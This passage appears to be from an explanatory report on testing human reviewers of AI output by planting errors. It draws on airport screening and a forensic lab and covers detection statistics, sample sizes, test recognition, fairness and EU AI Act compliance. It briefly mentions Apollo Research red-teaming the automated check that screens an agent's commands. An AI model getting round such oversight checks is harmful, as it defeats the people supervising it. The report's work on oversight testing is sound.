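| 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.46 |

The distortion is worst where natural flaws are rarest, where a company also has the least other evidence about its reviewers. The actual shift could be smaller or larger than the formula predicts.

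The hit rate from a test can be corrected using the false-alarm rate from ordinary weeks, which can be measured without planting errors. During the test, B's hit rate of 66% and false-alarm rate of 11% give a d′ of about 1.64. In ordinary weeks, B wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs. Since d′ = z(H) − z(F), the hit rate in those weeks should be Φ(1.64 + z(0.05)), or about 50%. This assumes that planting changes only the criterion. If reviewers who expect more errors also read more of each output, their d′ rises during the test, and the corrected figure will be too high.

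### Measuring reviewers or keeping them alert

Planted errors can lead reviewers to expect errors, which spoils the measurement but may improve safety, since those reviewers should catch more real ones. Airports plant threats partly for this reason. The evidence that this works is mixed. Short bursts of frequent targets helped people find rare ones in searches like baggage screening. In face matching, however, Weatherford and colleagues report that bursts of fakes, warnings about errors and extra time to reconsider did not stop the criterion shift. Buser and colleagues did not compare screeners who saw planted threats with screeners who saw none.

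To measure how well reviewers catch errors, a company should plant errors at well below the natural rate and withhold the results until the round is over. To keep reviewers alert, it should plant errors often, tell them roughly how often, and promptly show them each one they miss. It shouldn't quote the hit rate on those frequent errors as evidence that the system is safe.

A company can also test whether frequent planting helps. It could randomly assign half its reviewers to frequent planting and the other half to none, then give both halves the same few extra hidden errors and score only those. It should also compare false alarms, because a higher hit rate could come entirely from reviewers being more willing to flag errors. That greater willingness might still be worthwhile if missed errors do serious harm.

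Airports already have a separate measure, since they send real prohibited items through security as well as planting pictures. Buser and colleagues advise against dropping these covert tests, partly because screeners who only ever see planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that nothing was planted. Reviewers of AI output could make the same mistake. A reviewer who flags an output and sees the message "not a test" should treat the problem as possibly real.

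### One hidden item or many

Planting only one error per reviewer barely changes the base rate of errors, and reviewers can't learn from earlier planted errors. Anthropic's test of permission prompts used this design with 1,053 testers and found a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. But this design can't measure how good an individual reviewer is or whether they have improved, and few organisations have the thousand or so reviewers needed for that precision.

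The alternative is to give fewer people more items each. Results from the same person tend to be similar, so each one adds less information about reviewers in general. If N results come from people with m items each, and a share ρ of the variation in single results reflects lasting differences between people, they provide about as much information as N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] results from separate people. In the airport data, a reliability of 0.7 from 100 items implies a ρ of only about 0.02. At that ρ, 20 people with 50 items each would provide about as much information as 470 people with one item each. If ρ were 0.1, they would provide about as much as 170 people. People who review AI output may well differ from one another more than airport screeners, who have all passed the same certification.

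Giving each reviewer many items also makes feedback possible. When flaws are rare, ordinary feedback tends to make people more reluctant to report them, but feedback on planted errors they missed should make them more willing. It can also teach people what to look for, as it seems to have done in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. However, once reviewers have seen the answer to an item, it can't be used to test them again.

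### When reviewers recognise the test

Houston's analysts spotted tests by small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. Several blood kits arrived together with consecutive case numbers. One examiner identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun. In AI review, a missing discussion history, an odd timestamp or a style unlike the agent's might reveal a test.

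The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. This helps the quality staff fix the clues that give tests away, but Hundl and colleagues say it also made analysts hyperaware of the programme. A company could give reviewers a "this looks like a test" button and compare how often they press it on planted errors and on ordinary outputs. If the rates are about equal, reviewers are only guessing, but if the rate is much higher on planted errors, the hit rate partly measures their skill at spotting tests.

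Reviewers come to recognise repeated items, even realistic ones. The European airport replaced at least 10% of its pictures each year, and its hit rate still rose slowly. It helps to keep some planted errors away from anyone who trains the reviewers. Anthropic did the equivalent with the automated check that now screens its agent's commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, shared one set of successful attacks so that Anthropic could strengthen the check, then tested it again on attacks Anthropic had not seen.

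### Planted errors that escape

A planted error that reviewers miss could end up in use. The Houston laboratory limits this risk by using staff members' fingerprints under invented names. It also chooses property and other non-violent crimes, because examiners search prints from those cases only in a local database. The laboratory keeps a list of staff DNA profiles so that none enters the national database by mistake.

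The safest way to test reviewers of AI output is to show them an altered copy, as Anthropic did with its permission prompts, while the real output is held back. In a code review, the company could put the flaw on a separate branch that its software blocks from release, whatever the reviewer decides. Somebody must still review the real output afterwards, just as a screener looks at the bag again. If a team can't make such a copy safely, as with changes to a live patient record, it should run the test in a simulation.

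### Fairness to the people under test

Under European Union rules, screeners who score too low on planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores. These consequences are unfair when the scores come from too few planted items. A reviewer who catches 80% of flaws on average has a 9% chance of scoring below a 70% pass mark on a test with 20 planted errors, but less than a 1% chance on a test with 100. In the last half-year of the airport study, 82% of screeners had seen too few planted threats for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8.

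It's fairer to start with group scores, and to judge individuals only on a long test that draws items at random and counts false alarms. If false alarms aren't counted, the easiest way for reviewers to protect their jobs is to flag everything. Reviewers should also know that the company plants errors and how it uses the results. The screeners and the Houston analysts both knew that hidden tests took place, so only the timing has to be secret.

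The organisations that run the tests need checking too. In 2016, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that some airports had not submitted required data on how well their staff identified prohibited items. The US airport security agency had also concluded that the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes were unreliable. If an outside body repeated a sample of the tests, it would be harder for managers to report flattering results.

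### Testing for legal compliance

The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight but sets no minimum hit rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), describes two ways an auditor could check compliance. With a checklist, the auditor would confirm, for example, that overseers had received training and that a stop button exists. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while the auditor recorded whether they detected bad outputs and overrode them correctly. The paper suggests combining the two, using an empirical test where the checklist leaves doubt.

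The checklist requires few resources, but a reviewer can satisfy every item on it and still approve nearly everything. The paper also warns that, without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best possible.

Planted errors would let a regulator set a concrete standard. Suppose the regulator wants a true hit rate above 80% and will accept at most a 5% chance of passing a team whose true rate is exactly 80%. The team would then have to catch at least 87 of 100 planted errors. The standard would also need to cap false alarms and specify how often the test may plant errors, since a company could raise its score by planting them more often. A small business could find it hard to reach 100 planted errors, so suppliers might have to provide ready-made test sets that several customers share.

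Planting errors works only for flaws that people can define in advance, so it suits inaccuracy better than unfairness. Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often to repeat an empirical test, but mention AI updates and staff changes as possible triggers. An update is the stronger reason to build new test items, because the updated AI may make mistakes that the old planted errors don't resemble.
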